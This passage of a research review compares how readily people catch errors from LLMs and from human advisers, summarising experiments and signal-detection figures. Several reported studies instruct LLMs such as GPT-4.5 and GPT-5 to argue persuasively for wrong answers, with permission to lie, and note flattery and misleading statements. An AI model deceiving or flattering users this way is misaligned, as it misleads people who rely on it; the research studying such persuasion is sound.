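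Another review, a meta-analysis summarized in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, separates decision-makers, who must accept or reject a recommendation, from bystanders, who only evaluate content. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. People were more willing to adopt a health plan from a human, but they rated an AI's plan just as highly when they didn't have to follow it. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little personal relevance.

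The bystander result is compatible with the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. Their participants were also bystanders, and the label strongly affected their scores, but only for fallacious comments. If Nahar and colleagues had used only sound comments, they would have found average scores between 3.77 and 3.88 and concluded that people don't care who wrote a comment. A study that asks people to evaluate good content from both sources can therefore find no preference and still miss a large effect on how they treat bad content. Most experiments on preference don't vary whether the content is wrong, which limits what they can show about errors.

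### ChatGPT, a fellow student or an expert

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, directly compared an LLM with human advisers. In their main experiment, 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 short news articles in Japanese. People had written some, GPT-2 (an early LLM) had written others, and the rest began with human text that GPT-2 had continued. For each article, participants estimated what percentage a human had written. They then saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student and could revise their own.

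Participants relied more on ChatGPT's advice than on fellow students' advice, even though the advice was only a number and fluent prose couldn't influence them. The two sources were almost equally accurate, averaging 72.1% for ChatGPT and 71.9% for students. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 60.3%. Participants with ChatGPT's advice improved from 70.3% to 73.4%, and those with a fellow student's advice improved from 71.3% to 72.7%. Relying more on the AI therefore did no harm here and probably helped a little, since combining two imperfect estimates is usually more accurate than using either alone.

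Fu and Hanaki later ran an additional experiment with linguists as advisers. Participants relied on the linguists more than on fellow students. Reliance on linguists was lower than reliance on ChatGPT had been in the main experiment, but higher than reliance on ChatGPT in the additional one. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about ChatGPT's ability to recognize AI text had changed between the two experiments. If so, findings about how far people trust AI go out of date, and a study from 2023 may not describe readers in 2026.

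Participants may also have had a particular reason to trust ChatGPT on this task, since one LLM could plausibly recognize another's writing. Fu and Hanaki mention other experiments with mixed results. In one, people were more likely to act on advice labelled as coming from AI than on the same advice labelled as coming from peers. In another, on numerical estimates, people did not generally rely more on AI. In a third, on medicine and finance, people changed their decisions more in response to human experts than to AI.

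The direction of the belief effect therefore seems to depend on the task and on which human the AI is compared with. A tax calculation is impersonal, and most people probably think a computer is better at it than a friend, so they may follow an AI's wrong figure more readily than a friend's. The reverse may be true of personal advice, such as whether to leave a job. This is an inference from studies of preference, however. People who give a source more weight will follow more of its errors unless they also get better at spotting them, and few of these experiments measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. They also mostly tested people who hadn't yet seen the adviser be wrong, and people can lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes.

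### Programming answers and tweets with the source hidden

To measure the effect of the text itself, researchers have to hide who wrote it and see which errors readers catch. The best-known studies of this kind used models that are now several generations old, so their error rates are out of date, but readers may still be misled in the same ways.

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. They then showed 12 participants, mostly students with at least three years of programming experience, pairs of answers to the same question. Each pair contained one answer by ChatGPT and one by a person, in the same format and in random order. The pairs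 covered eight questions, and ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of them.

Participants failed to identify 39% of the wrong ChatGPT answers. They could search the web and run the code, and all of them tested part of at least one answer, but they had only 20 minutes for about five questions. When asked why they had missed an error, seven of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and easy-to-read explanations. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong.

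The study is too small for the 39% to mean much by itself. Participants rated 56 pairs of answers. If wrong answers came up in proportion, the figure rests on about 35 judgments, and even if these were independent, the true rate could be anywhere between about 23% and 55%. The study also has no comparable figure for human errors, because participants never had to spot a wrong answer by a person. The human answers were ones that users of the site had accepted, and Kabir and colleagues used them to help decide whether ChatGPT was right.

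Kabir and colleagues' comparison of 2,000 further pairs of answers suggests why LLM errors might be hard to see. ChatGPT's answers contained 10% fewer tentative words ("perhaps") and 83% fewer fillers ("you know"), and they scored 13% higher on a measure of confident, authoritative language. People wrote things like "btw" and "I guess", and warned about side effects more often. A programmer who reads "I guess" has a reason to test the code. In the smaller set of 517, only 2% of ChatGPT's coding mistakes were syntax errors, which a computer rejects at once, while 48% were logic errors. As with Panko's spreadsheets, few of the mistakes were the kind that look wrong on the page.

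Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, used true and false texts written by people and by GPT-3, so their results do allow a comparison. They collected 220 tweets on 11 subjects that attract misinformation, such as vaccines, climate change and the shape of the Earth. Twitter users wrote half of the tweets and GPT-3 wrote the other half. The 697 participants judged whether tweets were true or false without being told who had written them. The last column below is approximate because it treats the average scores as if they came from a single reader.

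| Author of the tweets | False tweets marked false | True tweets marked false | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 92% | 28% | 2.0 |
| GPT-3 | 89% | 16% | 2.2 |

Readers caught slightly fewer of GPT-3's false tweets than of Twitter users', a statistically significant difference of three percentage points. But they also wrongly rejected far fewer of GPT-3's true tweets, so on balance they were slightly better at telling true from false when GPT-3 was the author. They were more inclined to call a tweet false when a Twitter user had written it, whether or not it was false.

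This may be because real tweets are often badly written or hard to understand out of context. Readers took an average of 29 seconds over a true tweet by a person and 21 seconds over a true one by GPT-3, although the tweets were about the same length. Detection rates were probably high for both sources because of the subjects chosen. Most people have already decided whether the Earth is flat, so they don't need to rely on the author's tone. Spitale and colleagues also left out GPT-3 tweets that didn't follow their instructions. When they requested false tweets, GPT-3 produced them 80 times out of 102.

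Readers haven't always done well in other comparisons. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2023 study by Chen and Shu, who found misinformation from LLMs such as GPT-3.5 harder for people to identify than misinformation written by humans. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) cites experiments by Kreps and colleagues in which readers found AI-generated news articles as credible as human ones, or more so. Credibility ratings alone don't show whether readers can tell the true articles from the false ones.

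### Arguing for a wrong answer

Unlike a tweet, a chatbot can respond to a sceptical reader. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes experiments in which participants took a ten-question quiz while exchanging messages with a persuader, either another person or an LLM. The persuader argued for the right answer in some conditions and for a wrong one in others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

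The first experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the LLM. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer about 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a person did. They chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85% when a person did. When Claude argued for wrong answers, quiz takers were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people who took the quiz alone, compared with about 8 points when a person argued for them.

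The 11-point gap for wrong answers is one of the more direct signs that people miss more errors when an LLM makes them, but it is less striking beside the figures for right answers. If rejecting the persuader's answer counts as flagging an error, quiz takers had a d′ of about 1.3 with Claude and 1.4 with a person. Most of the gap therefore comes from people agreeing with Claude more often, whether it was right or wrong. The same pattern appeared with GPT-3's tweets and with the friendly chatbot that Yazan and colleagues tested.

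In a second experiment, the LLM DeepSeek-V3 was more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers, which would mean that quiz takers were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones with the LLM than with a person. An analysis of the messages suggests that the LLMs expressed more conviction than the human persuaders. If that is why they were more persuasive, it fits the research on the confidence heuristic. A person who has to defend a wrong answer for a small bonus may sound half-hearted, and quiz takers can notice that.

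Neither experiment shows how people respond to ordinary mistakes, because the persuaders were trying to mislead, whereas an LLM that gets a date wrong usually states it in passing. The human persuaders weren't experts or professional salespeople, and a good salesman might have done much better. Quiz takers may also have been able to tell from the speed or polish of the replies whether they were talking to a person, so the results could reflect their beliefs about the source as well as the text itself.

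### Recognizing an AI author and recognizing an error

News reports often say that people can't detect AI text, usually meaning that people can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. Fu and Hanaki cite a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues of 56 studies, in which people identified AI-generated text correctly 52% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how many false statements they would have caught.

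The studies of programmers and tweets show that people can be good at recognizing an LLM's writing but bad at finding its errors, or the reverse. Kabir's participants picked out ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, mainly from its formal style, structure and length, but missed about two fifths of its errors. Spitale's participants took 63% of the human tweets to be human, and also 63% of GPT-3's, so they could not tell the two apart (d′ = 0). Yet they caught 89% of GPT-3's false tweets. The two tasks depend on different clues. Tidy headings suggest that an LLM wrote an answer, but they don't help readers find errors, because correct answers have them too. A reader needs to know something about vaccines to see that a tweet about them is false.

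Many experiments have confused authorship with accuracy by asking participants only whether an article was "real" or "fake". A machine's accurate paraphrase of a true story could count as either. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) avoided this in *Can Humans Tell?* by giving readers separate sliders for whether a person or a machine had written a piece of news and whether it was legitimate. They collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants on text from news sources and six LLMs. Participants gave human and machine text almost the same average authorship ratings, and text from small models passed as human about as easily as text from GPT-4o.

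About 98% of the texts in the collection were machine-written, so, as Loth and colleagues acknowledge, the study is better evidence about differences between models than between models and people. Participants also differed in how readily they objected to texts in general. One group gave low ratings to everything, whoever had written it, and another trusted nearly everything. After about 30 items, participants increasingly defaulted to answering "fake".

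Even a reader who could recognize AI text perfectly would find that this helped little in detecting errors. Suppose she reads 100 statements by people, of which 5 are wrong, and 100 by an LLM, of which 10 are wrong. If she rejects everything by the LLM, she catches 10 of the 15 errors, or 67%, but she also rejects 90 of the 185 correct statements, or 49%. Her d′ is about 0.5, and she misses every error made by a person. She would do even worse in a subject where the LLM was more accurate than the people.

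People who type a question into a chatbot know that an AI wrote the answer. Shaw and Nave's participants and those who asked about films in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues also knew they were consulting an AI, but they still accepted most of its wrong answers.

Failing to recognize the author can still indirectly lead readers to miss errors. A lawyer who knows that an LLM drafted a brief has a reason to look up every citation, and one who thinks a colleague wrote it may not bother. The results of Nahar and colleagues also suggest that readers who mistake an LLM's argument for a person's may judge it more leniently, as readers did when comments were labeled as human. Loth and colleagues want publishers to attach a verifiable record of origin to each text, which would prevent that mistake. But a record of origin doesn't show whether a statement is true, and in Nahar's experiment,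 telling readers that an AI had written the comments made them no more critical of bad reasoning than telling them nothing.

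## Learning from experience which adviser to distrust

Most people regularly get advice from the same few colleagues and the same chatbot, so they can judge it by the source's past accuracy as well as by a label saying what kind of source it is. Someone who has learned that an adviser is often wrong should reject more of its errors, even on subjects they know nothing about, though they will also reject more of its good advice. This works only if people find out about the errors and then trust the adviser less because of them.

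### What people learn about human advisers

*Trust is a two way street* cites several studies that found people are reluctant to follow a human adviser who has been wrong before. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) examined how advisers' reputations form. Three of their studies measured how much weight people gave an adviser's opinion, and a fourth measured how much they would pay for it. Participants formed a view of an adviser quickly but revised it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

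Some participants could tell good advisers from bad ones without learning the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen. Participants guessed the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution, and the adviser gave a best guess and a range. A range from 1100 to 2020 suggests that the adviser has little idea of the date. A guess of 1450 suggests the same to anyone who knows roughly when the United States began. A guess of 1778 may sound about right even to someone who couldn't have come up with the date (1787) alone, and so make the adviser seem more reliable.

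Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested this kind of learning with a task that required no knowledge. Two boxes of dots flashed on a screen for about a sixth of a second, and participants judged which box had more. They stated how sure they were, heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, and could then change their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. In each pair, one adviser was well calibrated and always right when it sounded sure. Half of the 46 participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

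Over 500 trials, participants came to rate the accurate and the calibrated advisers as more competent, and were more influenced by them. Feedback did not significantly change either result, but with 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the group without feedback, the effects on influence were significant and the effects on ratings were borderline.

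Pescetelli and Yeung think that people without feedback use their own answers as a substitute for it. Suppose a judge is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their mistakes are independent. On a question with two options, they will agree with probability

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better advisers on 62% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. The judge can tell the advisers apart better by giving more weight to agreement and disagreement on questions they feel sure about.

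This method fails when advisers share the judge's mistakes. In another experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied how often advisers agreed with participants independently of how often they were right. Without feedback, participants' ratings of competence depended on agreement and not on accuracy, although accuracy slightly affected how much the advice influenced them. Even with feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them more often higher than equally accurate ones who agreed less. So a colleague who has the same misconceptions as the reader will seem more reliable than he is, and so may a chatbot that tends to tell users they are right.

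### Losing confidence in an algorithm

People seem to be less forgiving of machines than of other people. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published five studies in which participants saw forecasts made by a statistical model, by a human, by both, or by neither. Some forecasts predicted how well business students would do, based on their applications. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's future forecasts or to the human's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

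People may not abandon an LLM as quickly after seeing it make mistakes as these studies suggest. In most of them, the human forecaster was the participant, so some of the aversion may have been a preference for one's own judgment. The model also produced only numbers, whereas an LLM that has just been wrong can produce a fluent argument for its next answer, and people may judge the LLM by that argument instead of its record.

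### An LLM that is always, sometimes or never right

Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Students first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, logic, probability and general knowledge, and said how sure they were of each answer. For example, they were asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that is accelerating forward (the answer is forward). The questions were deliberately tricky, and the students got only 49% right.

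Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, with permission to lie. The students knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct. After each conversation, which took a little over a minute on average, they could change their answer.

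The first four conversations established the LLM's track record. The LLM argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. These conversations covered questions the student had answered very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The student had been unsure about the fifth question. The LLM always disagreed with the student on it and was right about half the time.

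The screen showed the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment, with 123 students, but not in the second, with 128. The table shows how many students adopted the LLM's answer to the fifth question.

| LLM's record on the first four questions | Follow rate with feedback | Follow rate without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

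With feedback, students followed the LLM less if it had a bad record. The difference between an LLM that was always right and one that was never right is clear (p = .005), but the two smaller differences could be due to chance. Without feedback, students followed an LLM that had been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had been right four times in a row.

Even with feedback, 61% of students followed an adviser they knew had been wrong every time. Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure students were of their own answers. Whether 61% is unreasonable depends on what students expected beforehand. After seeing four errors in four answers, someone who started with no idea how accurate the adviser was should give it about a one in six chance of being right next time. But someone who started with as much trust as if they had seen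 it get nine out of ten answers right should, after the same four errors, still put that chance at 9 in 14, or 64%. Many students have used chatbots for years, and four mistakes in a strange quiz may not outweigh that experience.

Jones and colleagues had predicted that students would be wary of the LLM at first and come to trust it as it proved reliable. But students followed its advice at a high rate from the start, and without feedback they continued to do so. Feedback mainly gave students a reason to trust a bad adviser less, but they couldn't tell from it why the adviser was bad. Students who had seen the LLM fail every time thought it about equally likely that it had made honest errors (5.7 on a seven-point scale) and that somebody had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9).

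### Talking people out of a correct answer

An unsure student has little to lose by following an LLM on the fifth question. In their third experiment, however, Jones and colleagues used a question that each student had already answered correctly, with average confidence of 95%. The LLM always argued for the wrong answer, so every student who followed it gave up a correct one.

The experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also randomly assigned them either to have a conversation with an LLM or to see only a one-line hint that named an answer and said it came from an LLM assistant. The LLM or the hint had been right on either all or none of the first four questions.

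| What the student saw | Adopted the wrong answer after a perfect record | Adopted the wrong answer after four errors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

This confirms that people learn to distrust an LLM when they see the correct answers, and that they don't learn this without feedback, at least over four questions. The difference between 38% and 48% is in the wrong direction and could easily be due to chance.

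The left-hand column is more relevant to everyday use, since people mostly deal with an LLM that has usually been right. Among students who talked to such an LLM, 67% of those with feedback accepted its first error, compared with 38% of those without. Jones and colleagues don't test this comparison, but with about 50 students in each group, the difference is probably real. Feedback had shown these students that the LLM was right when they were confidently wrong, which made them worse at catching its first error. Feedback helps people decide how much to trust an adviser overall, but it doesn't necessarily help them find its mistakes.

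Students didn't need a conversation to learn from a source's record. They also followed hints less often when the source had a bad record, and the effect of the record did not differ significantly between hints and conversations. The students seem to have learned simply whether the source's answers tended to be right or wrong. But conversation made wrong answers far more persuasive. Overall, 42% of students gave up their correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint.

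### Noticing errors without losing trust

Students seem to have had some ability to tell when the LLM was arguing for something false, although the results for the fifth question might suggest otherwise. When Jones and colleagues combined the first conversations from the first two experiments, they found that students who disagreed with the LLM adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was true and 57% when it was false. The LLM had no track record at that point, so the students must have been responding to what it said or to what they already knew.

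Students' confidence in their own answers seems to explain this. They felt sure of their answers to the first four questions, but in the first two experiments they did not feel sure of their answer to the fifth. Jones and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the conversations in which the adviser's record could not have shown whether it was telling the truth.

| Person's confidence in their own answer | Predicted to adopt a true answer | Predicted to adopt a false answer | Truth advantage |
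|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

People who were confident and right kept their answer against the LLM much more often than people who were confident and wrong. Stubbornness can't explain this difference, because stubborn people would keep wrong answers as well as right ones. People who are right may have better reasons for their answer, which may help them see the flaws in an argument against it. In the third experiment, true answers had an advantage over false ones only in conversations. Students who saw one-line hints without feedback adopted 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones on the first four questions.

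Students who said they liked effortful thinking were also harder to persuade. Students who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on questions about those subjects, although they had initially answered more of those questions correctly.

This evidence is less firm than the main results. Jones and colleagues hadn't planned most of these analyses, and in the third experiment the very first conversations without feedback showed almost no advantage for true answers (65% against 59%). The overall advantage also arose partly because the LLM sometimes conceded when it had to defend a falsehood. One question was about when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9, and when the LLM had to argue for day 5, it conceded 54% of the time. Without the conversations in which the LLM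 conceded, the overall advantage of true answers was just short of statistical significance (81% against 73%, p = .053).

Still, students without feedback caught a good share of the false answers early on, then trusted the LLM on the fifth question as if its earlier answers had all been correct. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the LLM was unreliable.

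Another, simpler reason may be that students often ended up agreeing with the LLM even when it was always wrong. In the second experiment, the LLM that was never right agreed with each student on two of the first four questions, because the student was wrong about them too. On the other two, students adopted its answer 53% of the time. If they kept their answers when the LLM agreed with them, they ended up sharing its view on about 3.1 of the four questions, compared with about 3.7 for the LLM that was always right. The LLM that was never right would then have seemed right about three quarters of the time. This fits students' ratings of how often the LLM had been wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the LLM that was never right an average of 4.0 and the one that was always right an average of 3.0.

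The same problem arises whenever people have no feedback, because every error they miss looks like good advice. Suppose that someone counts an adviser as right whenever they accept its answer. Then

apparent difference between two advisers = real difference × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a person detects 50% of errors and mistakes 20% of correct answers for errors. An adviser who is right 95% of the time will then seem right 78.5% of the time, and one who is right 75% of the time will seem right 72.5% of the time, so a real difference of 20 percentage points looks like 6. People who are bad at detecting errors are therefore also bad at learning which advisers to distrust.

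The agreement formula that Pescetelli and Yeung used is a special case of this one. A judge who is right 70% of the time and treats every disagreement as the adviser's mistake has a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%. A 20-point difference between advisers then looks like 8 points to the judge. A judge who is right half the time learns nothing, because the two rates are equal.

Jones and colleagues designed their study so that students could not tell from the LLM's agreement whether it was reliable. Each student had been wrong about two of the first four questions and right about two, and felt sure about all of them. Whether the LLM was always right or never right, it agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. The students therefore had only the LLM's arguments to go on, which let the researchers separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of agreement.

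In the survey that began each experiment, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, largely because the survey used trick questions. In ordinary life, people's confident beliefs are presumably right more often. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own town or job can recognize bad answers and learn from them. So the experiments probably understate how well people learn whom to distrust without feedback when they know the subject. The experiments may be a better guide to subjects people know little about, which are also the ones they are most likely to ask about.

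### Human and LLM advisers compared

The fourth experiment comes closest to directly testing whether people detect more errors by other people than by LLMs. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and paired some of them. One person in each pair was the adviser and got the same instructions as the LLM, to persuade the other person of an assigned answer. Other participants talked to GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. Advisers argued for the right answer on either all or half of the first four questions, and everyone saw the correct answer after each conversation. This time participants' confidence was around 90% on all five questions. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time.

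Participants adopted 63% of the LLM's false answers to the fifth question but 33% of the human advisers' false answers. If a rejected answer counts as a detected error, participants detected 37% of the LLM's errors and 67% of the human advisers' errors. With 263 participants, the difference is too large to be due to chance. But participants also adopted more of the LLM's true answers (78% compared with 65%), so a greater willingness to accept the LLM's answers, true or false, explains part of the difference.

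Jones and colleagues don't report d′, but their percentages imply a value of about 0.4 for the LLM and 0.8 for people:

LLM: z(0.37) − z(0.22) = −0.33 + 0.77 = 0.44

H: z(0.67) − z(0.35) = 0.44 + 0.39 = 0.83

On these figures, participants were about half as sensitive to errors when the adviser was an LLM, but the evidence for that difference is weak. The paper's own test of whether the truth advantage differed between human and LLM advisers was not significant (p = .271). A rough 95% interval for the difference in d′ runs from −0.3 to 1.0, so people may have been slightly better at judging the LLM. The threshold for objecting, c, differs more clearly. It was about 0 with a human adviser, meaning participants were neither reluctant nor eager to object, and about 0.55 with the LLM, meaning they were markedly reluctant.

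The adviser's record also affected participants more when the adviser was an LLM. They followed the LLM 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right on half of the questions. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. This partly agrees with Dietvorst and colleagues, since a few mistakes reduced how often participants followed the LLM far more than how often they followed a person. But participants trusted the LLM much more to begin with. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted the LLM's answer 83% of the time and a person's 50%. Even after two mistakes in four, they followed the LLM about as often as a person who had been right every time.

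Participants noticed that consistently right human advisers had made few errors, but didn't rate them as significantly more reliable, probably because their explanations were poor. When human advisers had to argue for a true answer, they made at least one false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the LLM. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Someone who hears such a claim in support of a correct answer may conclude that the adviser was lucky.

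### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

The d′ of 0.8 for human advisers combines those who defended their own survey answer with those who had to argue for an answer they had rejected. Each group made up about half of the advisers, because Jones and colleagues assigned answers at random. The table separates the two groups and adds figures for first conversations. The d′ values are again calculated from the paper's percentages, and all rows cover only conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant.

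| Adviser and question | True answers adopted | False answers adopted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, fifth question | 78% | 63% | 0.4 |
| Human, fifth question | 65% | 33% | 0.8 |
| Human defending their own answer, fifth question | 56% | 43% | 0.3 |
| Human arguing against their own answer, fifth question | 74% | 26% | 1.3 |
| LLM, first question (all four experiments) | 82% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Human, first question | 51% | 43% | 0.2 |

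The human advisers who defended their own answers are the better model of ordinary human error, because someone who makes an honest mistake believes the wrong answer. Participants were no better at judging these advisers than at judging the LLM. They seemed better at judging human advisers overall almost entirely because some advisers had to argue for answers they didn't believe. Those advisers argued poorly when the answer was false, perhaps because they found it hard to make a good case or felt uncomfortable misleading someone.

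GPT-5 was in a similar position to those reluctant advisers, since Jones and colleagues say their models could have answered the questions correctly without the instructions to persuade. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people find deliberately false arguments harder to resist from an LLM than from an untrained person. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes, because GPT-5 argued for wrong answers only when instructed to. GPT-5 made a few ordinary mistakes while arguing for right answers, such as overstating how tall Mount Everest would be on an Earth the size of a billiard ball, but Jones and colleagues don't report whether participants noticed them.

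These comparisons rest on small numbers. There were 123 fifth questions with a human adviser, so each percentage for people defending or opposing their own answers comes from about 30 conversations. There were only 56 first conversations with human advisers, and the first conversations with an LLM include students who talked to GPT-4.5. The table can't support a firm conclusion that people are less sensitive to LLM errors, because they appear more sensitive to human errors on the fifth question but to LLM errors on the first. It also doesn't prove that people judge LLMs as well as they judge each other.

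The advisers also differed in ways unrelated to honesty. The LLM's messages had a median length of 237 characters, compared with 56 for the human advisers' messages, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13%. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident in an LLM's answers but no better at judging them, which would produce the kind of higher threshold seen here. The human advisers were also ordinary participants who had found the same questions hard. A physics teacher would presumably have written longer and better arguments, and might have been as hard to resist as the LLM when wrong.

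Human advisers conceded in 6% of their conversations, while GPT-5 never did, and some other human advisers didn't argue for their assigned answer. But this lack of effort isn't the main reason their false answers failed to persuade participants. After Jones and colleagues removed such conversations from the combined data for the first and fifth questions, participants still adopted 64% of the human advisers' true answers and only 37% of their false ones.

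Nobody told participants with an LLM adviser what it was, but 94% identified it as an AI afterwards, perhaps because it produced text so quickly. Their beliefs about AI could therefore have affected how they responded, as source labels sometimes do, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the text. People with a human adviser were split almost evenly over whether it was a person or an AI, and they were about equally likely to be persuaded either way (51% and 47%). That suggests the text mattered more than beliefs about who wrote it, at least when a person wrote it.

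### Learning from a long record

Five conversations in one sitting are a poor substitute for years of use. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers. Shaw and Nave found that people rejected far more of a chatbot's errors when they received both rewards and feedback, so a user with more at stake might learn faster than these participants.

Advisers outside the laboratory are harder to learn about, because they are rarely wrong four times in a row. Suppose one adviser is right 95% of the time and another 90%, so the second makes twice as many errors. Someone who learns the correct answer every time would need about 430 answers from each adviser to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them. Someone who learns it only one time in ten would need about 4,300 from each.

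In practice, as Jones and colleagues point out, feedback often comes late or never, and can be hard to interpret. A job application may fail because the chatbot gave bad advice or because another applicant was better qualified. A wrong answer to a historical question may have no visible consequences.

A record is also useful only as long as the adviser stays the same. People can learn over many years that a colleague is careful with figures and careless with dates, and that will probably still be true next year. Developers replace LLMs much more often, and what users have learned about one model may not apply to its successor. On the questions that both models discussed, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, so someone who had learned to be suspicious of GPT-4.5's compliments would have seen that warning sign less often with GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 used misleading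 statements more often when it argued for a false answer (84% against 66%).

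## What raises the detection rate

Developers replace LLMs too often for users to rely on a model's track record, so most attempts to raise the detection rate change what people do while they read an answer. A fair test must count how many right answers people reject as well as how many wrong ones, because a measure may only make people more suspicious of all answers. In earlier experiments, two measures did well on such tests: wording that matches the model's confidence, and rewards combined with feedback. Results for most others are more mixed.

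### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer before thinking about the question may consider only whether the answer sounds acceptable. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to make people think about the question first. They called these cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for checklists, pauses and other devices that interrupt a quick judgment.

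The experiment predates ChatGPT and used a simulated AI. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and picked a substitute. The AI identified the right ingredient for three meals out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three other groups had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table combines these three groups, whose results did not differ significantly.

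| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but it barely changed accuracy across all meals. The averages imply that participants rejected about 28% of the AI's correct suggestions when they saw them immediately and 33% with cognitive forcing. This mostly offset their gains on the AI's errors. On these rough figures, d′ still rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so participants seem to have become somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. But people with no AI did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong.

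Participants tended to do better on the AI's errors when they trusted the system less and liked using it less. This is a problem outside the laboratory, where people can often turn off a feature that annoys them. Buçinca and colleagues also warn that cognitive forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. This held for the full task of choosing both ingredients, but people who didn't enjoy effortful thinking gained almost as much at finding the carbohydrates.

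*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extends the idea to people who write with an AI's help. It notes that a measure must demand enough effort to make people think, but that too much can overload them and worsen their work. Answering first is also harder to arrange for writing than for a choice of ingredients. A manager who wants a summary of a contract would first have to read the contract and write her own summary, which is the work she hoped to avoid.

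Answering the question themselves first doesn't always protect people from an LLM's errors either. It made the physicians in the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues less deferential, but an LLM still persuaded many students in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues to abandon a correct answer.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation might help readers notice wrong answers because it gives them more to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 American adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from "Theta", a fictional LLM. The researchers prepared Theta's responses using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an LLM-based search engine, and made half of its answers wrong. The answers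 came with an explanation, with links to three sources, with both or with neither.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 0.10 |

The d′ values, calculated from the paper's percentages, are so low because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answers therefore seemed more plausible than the right ones.

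Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Even in the best case, participants accepted 68% of Theta's errors.

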